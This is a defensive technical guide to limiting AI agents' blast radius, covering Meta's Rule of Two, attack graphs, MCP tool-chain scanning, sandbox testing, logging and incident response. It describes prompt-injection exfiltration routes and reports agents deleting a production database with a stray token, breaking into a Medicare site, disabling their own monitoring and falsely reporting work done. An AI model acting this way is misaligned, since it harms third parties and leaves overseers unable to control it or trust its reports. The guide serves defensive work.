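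Willison found that vendors usually fixed such flaws in their own products quickly, by closing the outbound route. No vendor can do this for a user who combines one company's mail server with another's browser tool, so Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether.

The test works well on the Cowork disclosure, where the shared folder held private data, a planted file supplied the untrusted content, and an allowed domain accepted uploads to a stranger's account. A reviewer who checked only that Cowork had an allowlist would have missed that all three were present together.

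Willison wrote in 2025 that a model would very probably obey a planted instruction, but the strongest models now resist nearly all such instructions on a first attempt. This makes it harder to steal data from an agent with all three properties. The trifecta still shows how much damage a rare success could do, and attackers can keep trying. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes tests in which attackers who adapted their methods got past 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

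The trifecta's bigger limitation is that it covers only data theft, as Willison acknowledges. It doesn't cover the PocketOS incident, in which an agent deleted the production database without reading hostile text or sending anything to a stranger. Closing the outbound route also wouldn't stop an agent from following an attacker's planted instruction to wipe the user's files.

### Meta's Rule of Two

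Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover damage as well as theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs some other reliable check. Meta gives three hypothetical agents that satisfy the rule:

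| Agent | Properties it keeps | How the developer limits the remaining one |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Reads the open web and holds the user's private details | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent can't visit addresses it has made up |
| Web research assistant | Reads the open web and sends requests to any site | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins |
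| Internal coder | Has access to some production systems and can change them | A filter admits only data from trusted authors |

An agent's permissions can also change during a session. For example, the agent could research a problem on the web and then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. Any text planted on the web pages it read would still be in the model's context, so the agent would also have to lose its ability to change internal systems.

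Willison liked the rule but objected that Meta's original diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things "safe", even though that combination can do harm without private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that access to any sensitive system counts under the second property. An agent without that property can change things only where the change doesn't matter to its user's security, such as in a tight sandbox.

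That reply considers only the user. The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian Medicare website in June 2026 had been researching public spending figures. Such a task needs only web pages and an open connection, so it closely matches Meta's web research assistant. The rule would let such an agent run unsupervised, and the harm would be to someone else's server.

The internal coder shows a different gap in the rule. It satisfies the rule because it reads only trusted material, yet it can change production systems with few human checks. PocketOS's agent had the same two properties once it found a token that worked on production, and it deleted the database without anyone planting malicious input.

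Meta states that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege instead of replacing it. These cases therefore don't refute the rule, but they mean that a company can't treat compliance with it as evidence of a small blast radius.

Many useful agents can't pass the test. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, argues that people mostly want agents that read their data, understand outside information and act on it, which takes all three properties. McKerchar has seen pilot projects fail because the agent was too restricted to be useful. Meta's fallback for agents with all three properties is supervision, but this does little to limit the damage they can do if people approve dangerous commands as readily as Anthropic's testers did.

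### Effective authority

A test that also covers mistakes has to start from what the agent can do, regardless of who or what prompts it. Salomon and colleagues call this effective authority, meaning what the agent can cause given its combined tools, credentials, connections and enforced controls.

An agent's effective authority can be smaller than a tool's description suggests. If a database tool offers deletion but the agent's login is read-only, the agent can't use the tool to delete data. Effective authority can also be larger than any single permission suggests. A production login may be acceptable when a person approves each command, and turning approvals off may be acceptable on a machine that holds no important logins. But an agent with a production login and approvals turned off can delete customer records without anyone reviewing the command first.

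Salomon and colleagues found this combination among three developers on one team. Two of the developers' agents dropped scratch tables in production. A reviewer listing effective authority would have noted, before either agent ran, that it could delete any production table, while a reviewer using the trifecta would have looked for hostile text and a way to send data out.

The reviewer then compares each effect with the agent's mandate, meaning the evidence of what somebody authorised it to do, including the user's instructions, company policy and any approved exceptions. This evidence may support an effect, contradict it or leave it unclear whether the effect was authorised, in which case a person should review it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take there.

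It is hard to make a complete list of what an agent can reach. PocketOS's agent found its token in a file unrelated to the task, so a list of the credentials the company meant to give it would have omitted that token. Reviewers need to include every credential the agent could find in the files it can read. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that effective authority is also hard to list when agents call services that call other services, delegate to sub-agents or change their environment as they work.

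They offer no validated score for ranking combinations of settings. They predict that rankings based on whole combinations will match experts' judgement better than rankings based on single settings, but they haven't tested this. For now, the concept can help reviewers examine an agent's combined reach, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find everything.

### Attack graphs

Network security has a more systematic way to search for combinations. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing) defines an attack graph as a compact representation of all paths through a system that end with an intruder's success. Scanners could already list each machine's weaknesses, but the graph showed how an intruder might use a minor weakness on one machine to reach another.

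Longstaff and Wing (2004), in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, include a formal definition:

G = (S, τ, S₀, Sₛ)

Here S is the set of states the system can be in, and τ is the set of possible steps from one state to another. S₀ contains the starting states, and Sₛ contains the states in which the intruder has reached the goal. An attack is any path from a state in S₀ to a state in Sₛ. Each step has preconditions, which must hold before the intruder can take it. Its effects may satisfy the preconditions of later steps, so a step that does no harm on its own can be essential to an attack.

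Security teams used to draw these graphs by hand, which is impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. The project automated the work with a model checker, a program that explores every state of a formal model. The user states a rule, such as "the intruder never gains administrator access to the database machine", and the program finds every path that breaks it. A further analysis finds a smallest set of steps the defender could block to stop the intruder. This helps someone setting an agent's limits, because one well-placed restriction can close many paths.

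The graph contains every attack possible in the model, but it may omit some real attacks. If a connection or credential is missing from the model, the graph can't show any path that uses it.

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to applications made of several AI agents. The user describes which agents receive outside input, which tools each can run, and how they pass data to one another, including through shared memory. The program combines these facts with a list of known weaknesses to work out the possible attacks. Gandhi and colleagues tried it on a trip planner and an automatic email responder, and produced graphs of multi-step attacks that they had also carried out on test versions.

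No standard list of language models' weaknesses existed, so the researchers had to start one. Each entry ties an attack to particular versions of a model. If a company switches to a new model with no entries, the graph may show no attack even though one would work. In the two trials, the graphs showed attacks the researchers already had in mind, so the trials are weak evidence that the method finds unknown ones.

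*AgentLens* (2026) adds the agent's built-in safeguards to the graph. The graph's nodes are the agent's components, and its edges show which component calls another or passes data to it. The program looks for paths from an outside entry point to a critical operation and assesses whether an attacker could satisfy or bypass each safeguard on them. Without this step, a graph can contain many paths that a working safeguard already blocks.

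All these graphs begin with an attacker or outside input, so they would also miss the PocketOS incident. The mathematics doesn't require an attacker, though, so a reviewer could define Sₛ as every state in which the production data is gone and include ordinary mistakes among the steps. The graph would then contain a path from a login error in staging, through the forgotten token, to the deleted volume. But somebody would have to think of those mistakes beforehand, and there is no catalogue of agents' mistakes comparable to the lists of known software flaws.

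### Chains of tools within one server

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest search so far for dangerous combinations of MCP tools. Its program, SCAN-MCP, builds a graph of the tools on each server. It first finds the code behind every tool, then uses a language model to mark where that code takes in outside data and where it does something consequential, such as writing a file or contacting another machine.

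For each ordered pair of tools, the model judges whether the first could supply data to the second or create a condition the second needs. Fixed rules then keep only chains of two to four tools that start with untrusted input and end in a consequential operation. For each remaining candidate, the model drafts a test and predicts its effect. Zha and colleagues call the result a reported finding. It becomes a confirmed finding only if a person runs the test on an isolated machine and sees the predicted effect.

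They ran SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, then checked every report from a sample of 100 servers:

| Type of finding | Reported, all servers | Reported, 100-server sample | Confirmed, 100-server sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool | 18,701 | 130 | 105 |
| Chain of tools | 8,422 | 20 | 19 |
| Total | 27,123 | 150 | 124 |

The researchers also ran the last tool in each of the 19 confirmed chains by itself, with the same starting conditions and privileges. It never produced the harmful effect, so someone testing it this way would have passed it. This is the most direct evidence that reviewing parts one by one can miss a real flaw.

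On the same sample, three other scanners that were set up to examine tools individually reported no chains. A language model that read the code without SCAN-MCP's graph and filters found six of the 19.

Most of the 8,422 reported chains are unconfirmed, and several reports can describe the same flaw, so the total is not a count of unsafe servers. Grouping similar reports reduces it to 6,848. All 19 confirmed chains came from nine of the 100 sampled servers. Servers with 50 or more tools account for almost a third of all chain reports, but the sample produced no reports from them, so its high confirmation rate may not apply to such servers. The researchers collected the servers between April and July 2025, and many have probably changed since.

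SCAN-MCP also misses some chains, so a server with no reported chains may still have some. With its filters turned off, it reported far more false chains but also eight real ones that the full version had left out.

More importantly for a deployed agent, SCAN-MCP examines one server at a time. A server with n tools has n × (n − 1) ordered pairs, so a server with ten tools has 90 and two such servers have 180 in total. An agent connected to both has 20 tools and 380 pairs. Scanning the servers separately misses the 200 pairs that combine a tool from each, including Snyk's example. Zha and colleagues leave chains across servers to future work, partly because servers can share data in ways that their code doesn't show.

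### Counting routes for two agents

Few users will build a formal graph, but anyone can make a rough count by hand. The two agents below are illustrative and don't describe any real deployment. A route here is a pairing of one source of untrusted content with one effect outside the machine:

possible routes = sources of untrusted content × outside effects

Agent A works on a copy of one repository, with no network access for its tools and no MCP servers. The repository is one source of untrusted content, because other people wrote some of its files. Agent A can't affect anything outside the machine, so it has 1 × 0 = 0 routes.

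Agent B works on the same repository but also reads fetched web pages, issues, database rows and messages, so it has five sources in total. It can have four outside effects, since it can push code, comment on issues, write to the database and send messages. Pairing each source with each effect gives 5 × 4 = 20 routes. For example, a stranger's issue could lead the agent to change the database, or a web page could lead it to send a message.

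Suppose the owner replaces the database login with a read-only one and turns off message sending. Agent B can still read all five sources it needs, but its only remaining outside effects are pushing code and commenting on issues. That leaves 5 × 2 = 10 routes, half the original number.

Because the number of routes is the number of sources multiplied by the number of effects, reviewing a new tool on its own understates what it adds. Before Agent B had a messaging tool, it had four sources and three effects, which made 12 routes. A reviewer looking only at the messaging tool would see one source and one effect, and so count one route. Connecting the tool adds eight routes: the one the reviewer counted, three from incoming messages to the existing effects, and four from the existing sources to outgoing messages.

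The count is right only if it includes every effect. It assumes that Agent B gets its web pages from a stored index, as Codex does by default. If Agent B fetched pages live, it would send requests to outside sites, which would add a fifth effect and bring the original total to 25.

The count also leaves out longer chains. If Agent B writes a planted instruction into an issue comment, another agent may read it and act on it with different permissions. A company with several agents therefore needs to trace which agents read what each one writes.

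The total measures neither probability nor severity. A model may resist nearly every instruction that arrives along a route, and one route may be worse than the other 19 together. Severity depends largely on the credential behind the effect:

| Outside effect | With a narrow credential | With a broad credential |
|---|---|---|
| Push code | Propose a change to one repository, which a person has to merge | Change the live code in every repository the company owns |
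| Comment on issues | Post in one private project | Publish private data in any public project |
| Write to the database | Add rows to a test copy | Delete the production tables |
| Send messages | Post in one team's channel | Email every customer from the company's address |

Replacing the broad credentials with the narrow ones leaves Agent B with 20 routes but makes nearly all of them far less dangerous. An owner with time for only one change should probably narrow the worst credential rather than reduce the number of routes.

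The severity of a route also depends on what the agent can read. The read-only login closes the five routes that end in a database write, but the agent can still read customers' records. A planted instruction could get it to paste them into a public issue comment. To prevent that, either the login must have no access to those records or the agent must be unable to comment in public.

An agent can make a mistake without reading anything from an untrusted source, so to assess the risk of mistakes the owner should count only the effects. Agent A has no effects outside the machine, Agent B starts with four, and the restricted version of Agent B has two. Agent A can still ruin its own copy of the repository, which is a serious loss if no other copy exists and a nuisance otherwise. At PocketOS, a count of routes from hostile text might have been zero, but a list of effects and the credentials that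 allow them would have included deleting production data, if someone had found the token.

The owner can further reduce the number of routes by splitting the work between two sessions. If a separate session with no outside effects reads the web pages and messages, the session that pushes code and comments on issues has only three sources, which leaves 3 × 2 = 6 routes. Somebody then has to carry information from one session to the other, which slows the work. The reduction holds only if they pass on specific facts, because free text could carry a planted instruction across and reopen the four closed routes.

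## Testing the limits and keeping them in force

The route counts for Agent B are correct only if every setting works. They are wrong if the read-only login can still write, or if the agent can contact a site that isn't on its allowlist. A settings file records only what somebody intended, so the owner has to test each limit to find out whether it works.

A flaw in Anthropic's sandbox runtime, the beta tool that can enclose the whole Claude Code process, shows why limits need testing. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that versions before 0.0.16 did not properly enforce the network limit if the policy listed no allowed domains. Someone might have written such a policy to block all network access. Anyone who read it would have thought the agent was offline, but a single request from inside the sandbox could have shown that it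 was not. INCIBE rates the flaw low-severity, and Anthropic has fixed it.

The same settings can also protect one computer better than another. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the policy. On native Windows, Codex has a fallback sandbox with weaker network isolation. The Linux sandbox may not work at all inside a Docker container that blocks functions the sandbox needs. A team should therefore test its settings on every kind of machine it uses.

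### Testing in both directions

Jarmak proposes testing that each boundary blocks forbidden actions and allows approved ones. The tester attempts a forbidden write with the agent's ordinary login, and the system that enforces the limit must refuse it. The tester then makes an approved change with the credential issued for it, and this must succeed. Neighbouring destructive actions attempted with the same credential must fail.

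Completing one task with a credential doesn't show what else it permits. PocketOS could have used its token to manage web domains for years without learning that the token could also delete storage volumes. Trying to delete an empty volume with it would have revealed the problem. A refusal on its own is also weak evidence that a credential has the right permissions, because a login with no permissions would pass the same test, even though it couldn't make the repair it was meant for.

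A limit passes a test only if the enforcing system blocks the action. If a user asks an agent to write outside its folder and the agent declines, the user has tested only the model's judgement on that occasion. Codex users can test the sandbox without involving the model by using `codex sandbox macos`, `codex sandbox linux` or `codex sandbox windows` to run a command of their choice inside it.

Rose gives a harmless example in *add codex debug seatbelt --log-denials*, a note on a change to Codex's code. Rose tried to write the word "foo" to a file in the home directory, and macOS returned "Operation not permitted". The `--log-denials` option, which OpenAI documents only for macOS, lists what the sandbox blocked. Rose's list included the file and three unrelated denials, but Rose warns that such a list can miss entries, so it is safer to check afterwards whether the file exists.

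The test has to use the permission profile that the agent runs under. The tester should also check that the same command succeeds outside the sandbox, since a failed download may only mean that the Wi-Fi is down. If a check did not demonstrably run on the right target, Jarmak records it as indeterminate and repeats it. To test a limit on reading secrets, the tester can put a dummy `.env` file as deep in the project as the deepest real one.

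A test that attempts a forbidden action needs a throwaway target, because the action will go through if the limit is broken. For a production database, a tester can check a login's permissions on an empty table created for the test. Some cloud services can also report whether a login is allowed to perform an action, without performing it.

Codex's test commands cover only the sandbox for local commands. OpenAI notes that MCP servers, app connectors, browser control and approved requests to leave the sandbox have separate controls. Codex could pass every sandbox test while a local MCP server writes to the home directory, so each executor needs its own test. This table gives a minimum:

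| Limit | Should fail | Should succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Folder | Creating a dummy file one folder above the writable root, through the shell and through the file tool | Editing a project file and running the project's tests |
| Network destination | Loading a harmless page from an unlisted site; uploading a dummy file to the tester's second account at a listed service | Installing a package from a listed site |
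| Tool server | Calling a tool that the owner has refused; opening a dummy file outside the server's permitted folder | Calling the tool that the task needs |
| Credential | Changing a dummy record with the read-only login; using a one-project token on another project | Reading the record; making the approved change with the credential issued for it |
| Backup | Deleting or overwriting a dummy backup, or shortening how long the store keeps it, with any credential the agent can find | Restoring a recent copy from the separate backup account |

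A limit passes only if every action in its row has the right result. If the product asks for approval instead of refusing, the tester should decline and check that nothing changed.

Tests for the credential and backup rows should also cover indirect routes. Jarmak recommends starting from the running process, not the architecture diagram, and listing every destructive action it can take without a new human decision. An agent that can't delete a backup directly might still be able to take on the backup administrator's role, edit the access policy or use an unrestricted service to delete it.

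Finishing a task doesn't show that the agent stayed within its limits. Jarmak cites Zhou and colleagues, who gave agents 328 tasks with risks deliberately added. In about 66% of 6,560 runs, the agent finished the task and also did something the researchers had defined beforehand as unsafe. Because the risks were added, the figure does not apply to ordinary work.

The published evidence for these practices, like that for containment in general, is mostly case reports, and nobody has measured how much damage such tests prevent.

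### Failures in custom components

In Anthropic's most consequential incident, its own allowlist proxy in Cowork failed, while the standard isolation software in its products held up. The standard parts included virtual-machine software, a container system called gVisor, and a Linux feature that restricts the requests a program can make to the operating system. Skilled attackers had been testing these for years before anyone built agents on them, so Anthropic had concentrated its review of claude.ai, its chat product, on the newer parts it had built around them.

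A simple network test would not have caught the proxy's failure, because the attacker's account was at a listed destination. This is why the table includes an upload to a second account. A test can check only for failures its author thought of, so custom components also need review by someone who did not design them.

Anthropic's conclusion is based only on its own products, and widely used software can still be unsafe, as the flaws in MCP's official kits showed. But a small company has even less reason than Anthropic to write its own sandbox or proxy if a well-tested one meets its needs.

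It also helps to know which protections would survive if others failed. Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Software outside the machine's own operating system enforces two of them, so they would still work if an agent took full control inside the machine. Anthropic deliberately keeps the other four minimal.

### What isolation hides

Many companies run endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. The agent ran in a virtual machine, and the boundary that contained it also blocked the monitoring, so the software could detect only a single virtual-machine process.

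Anthropic currently lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. These logs can help with repairs, but they can't stop an action that takes nine seconds. A company that needs live monitoring for legal or contractual reasons should settle this before it deploys the agent.

Codex has a similar conflict between isolation and logging. OpenAI warns that if a user runs the command-line version with network access off, Codex can't send its logs to a log collector. One solution is to allow network access only to the collector. The agent's commands may then be able to reach it too, so the collector should accept new entries but not let the sender change or delete old ones.

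### What to record and where to keep it

A log should record the configuration the agent ran under, the identity it used, who or what approved each action, and its effect. An investigator needs the configuration to tell whether a limit failed or was never on, and the identity to know which credential to cancel.

Codex can record most of this, but its log export was off by default as of June 2026. Logged events include the model, the sandbox and approval settings at the start of a conversation, the result of each tool call, and whether the user or a setting made each approval decision. OpenAI's list of example events does not include which credential a tool server used on a remote service, so a company may need the service's own logs as well.

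Ordinary security logs can show that a process started or a file changed, but not what the user had asked for. At OpenAI, an AI agent compares alerts from employees' computers with the Codex logs, including the original request, and passes its analysis to the security team. For internal use, OpenAI sets Codex to log the text of prompts, which it leaves out by default. Prompts and tool results can contain source code and passwords, so the log store is sensitive too.

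An action's effect should be checked in the system that holds the data, because an agent's own report can be wrong. Jarmak describes an agent that resumed an earlier attempt and found a nearly complete task list. It ticked off the remaining steps and declared the work done, although neither attempt had changed anything. This is one practitioner's anecdote, but comparing the files before and after would have shown that the report was false.

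Logs and monitoring settings have to be outside the agent's write access, because an agent that can edit them can remove the record of a mistake or stop recording. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened their own monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Codex normally keeps its log settings in a file in the user's home directory. The default sandbox stops commands from changing that file, but full access does not. It is safer to let only an administrator change the settings and to send each log entry to another machine promptly. The owner can test this by trying to edit an old entry from the agent's account. An alert when entries stop arriving would also reveal that logging had been turned off.

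Someone also has to be responsible for acting on alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before its models breached the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

### A record that stays open until the exposure ends

The settings that allowed the harmless DROP TABLE commands remained in place afterwards, so Salomon and colleagues want a standing record of such exposures. They would record an exposure only if the combination of settings outlasts a single session, applies to work that people expect the agent to do, and makes a serious effect possible. That effect must also exceed what somebody authorised, lack a required check, or be impossible to trace afterwards. These conditions exclude minor gaps in logging.

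For Agent B's database login, a record might look like this. The details are illustrative:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of the database team |
| Period of exposure | From 3 March, when a developer added the login, to 20 March, when the final test passed |
| Reachable effect | Deleting production tables without anyone's approval |
| Change made | Replaced the login with a read-only one and cancelled the old one |
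| Proof that the effect is no longer reachable | On every machine where Agent B runs, the new login can read an empty production table but not delete it, and the old login fails |

Investigators use the period of exposure to decide how far back to search the logs. Proof that the exposure is closed has to cover every affected machine, because an exposure that three developers share is still open if only two of them have fixed it. The proof also has to cover the old login, which may still be in a file that the agent can read.

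A month without incidents proves nothing, because the agent may not have had a task that led it to delete a table. An alert for DROP TABLE commands is not enough to close the record either, because the agent could damage the data in another way, and the alert might arrive after the deletion.

If the owner accepts the risk, the record should include the name of the person who accepted it and a date for reviewing the decision. Salomon and colleagues predict that such records will lead to more verified repairs and shorter exposures than handling alerts one by one, but they haven't tested this.

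### When to test again

A set of passed tests applies only to the configuration that produced it. Jarmak recommends repeating them after any change to a role, a credential's scope, a tool or the services that an agent can ask to act for it. In practice, these changes should trigger a review:

- a new writable root, or a new link or mount that leads out of an existing one;
- a new domain on the allowlist, or a broader wildcard;
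- a new tool server, a new version of one, or a change in its address or tools;
- a new token, or new permissions on an old one;
- a new model or a new version of the harness.

A new model doesn't change what the agent's credentials permit, but the agent may find routes that it missed with the old one. Jarmak also lists a new model as a reason to repeat an evaluation. The owner should therefore repeat both the boundary tests and any tests of the agent's behaviour, such as its response to planted instructions.

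Some changes happen without the owner's knowledge, since a remote server or cloud service can change at any time. Most of the tests in the table take seconds, so a company can run them automatically every night and run the slower restore test monthly. OpenAI's plan of action after the Hugging Face breach included regular automated security testing, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

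These reviews depend on knowing which agents and servers a company has. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents a program that searches Windows computers for unapproved agents. The program reads the settings in each user's profile, where harnesses usually list their MCP servers. But many harnesses also read a list inside the project, such as an `.mcp.json` file, and the program misses servers that appear only there.

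Someone who downloads a project may therefore add a tool server that no central inventory shows. A company should include project folders in its inventory searches and treat each newly downloaded project as a possible source of new servers. More frequent searches also help, since the program detected an intermittently running agent in about one scan in three. Canale and Soulis tested the program with artificial agents on one workstation, so that rate may differ elsewhere.

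### After an incident

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, describes what to do when its monitoring stops an agent. It advises against retrying the task automatically, and tells developers to preserve the records and compare the agent's actions with the intended work. Combined with Jarmak's advice and the lessons of PocketOS, Mittwald and the Medicare breach, this suggests the following order:

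1. Stop the agent and any automatic retries. A retry could repeat a payment or a deletion.
2. Cancel every credential that the agent held or could have read, working from an account and a machine that it couldn't reach.
3. Preserve the logs, request numbers, tool calls and workspace, including unfinished files. Don't delete the workspace to get a clean start.
4. Work out what changed by checking the affected systems themselves. Look for anything that could restore access or run later, such as new keys, hooks or tool servers.
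5. Tell the people whose data or systems the agent affected, including outsiders.
6. Restore the damaged data from the separate backup account.
7. Remove the access that made the damage possible, repeat the acceptance tests and update the exposure record. Only then restart the agent.

Stopping the agent does not undo what it has already done. OpenAI's monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitoring detects a problem. If the owner restores the data before revoking the old credential, perhaps because customers are waiting, the agent or a thief can damage the restored copy as well.
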